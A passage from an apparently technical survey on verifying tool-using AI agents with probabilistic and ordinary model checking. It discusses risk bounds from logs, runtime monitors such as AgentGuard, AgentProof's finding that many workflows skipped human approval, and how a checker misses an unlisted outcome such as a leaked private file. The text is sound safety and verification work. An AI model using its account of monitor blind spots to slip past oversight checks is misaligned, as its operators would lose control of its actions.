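In the file system, the largest difference the researchers measured between previous states was 0.08. Over the ten steps of an episode, this could raise the bound by as much as 0.4, eight times their risk limit of 0.05. The difference was within the range expected from chance alone, so it is not evidence of a violation, but the logs cannot establish a value of η small enough to ignore. For the office agent, η would have to be below 7 in 100 million to keep the increase in the bound below 1 in a million over 30 steps.

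### Model checking of agents in use

Few researchers have applied probabilistic model checking to tool-using agents. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and found only one that applies it to agent plans, the runtime monitor ProbGuard. When they repeated their search in September 2026 to check their method, they found eleven relevant papers that the review did not include. They name one of these, AgentGuard, as another example, so there may be other examples.

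AgentGuard learns a Markov decision process of an agent's behaviour while the agent is in use, and checks quantitative properties against it. This lets the model follow changes in tasks and tools, but rare transitions remain scarce. If the operators of the office agent started a new model after each update, the first day's million runs would give a worst-case bound of 52 per 100,000 with the confidence sets above. Recomputing such a bound after every run also requires confidence sequences.

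Ordinary model checking, which checks only whether a forbidden path exists, is more common in the review. Dantas and colleagues report that existing systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, because the number of states grows exponentially with the length of a plan. Fixed workflows are much easier to check. AgentProof, a program that examines the graph of steps in an agent's software, checked graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in less than a second. Of the 18 workflows it examined, 55% broke a rule requiring human approval.

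This kind of check is most convincing where ordinary software enforces the transitions. If the office agent's program cannot send mail to an outsider without a person's approval, a checker can prove this without estimating any probability. The checker also covers combinations of steps that testers would be unlikely to try. A written model also lets other people check the list of states and outcomes for mistakes, whereas the assumptions behind a test suite are often unstated.

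The guarantee is only as reliable as that list and the data behind it. Suppose the office agent's tool for saving files also publishes a private file through a public link once in two million steps, and the engineer lists only "saved" and "not saved" as its outcomes. A checker would certify that saving is harmless. The agent spends about 40,000 steps in Working during 4,000 logged runs, so the logs would have only a 2% chance of including such a leak.
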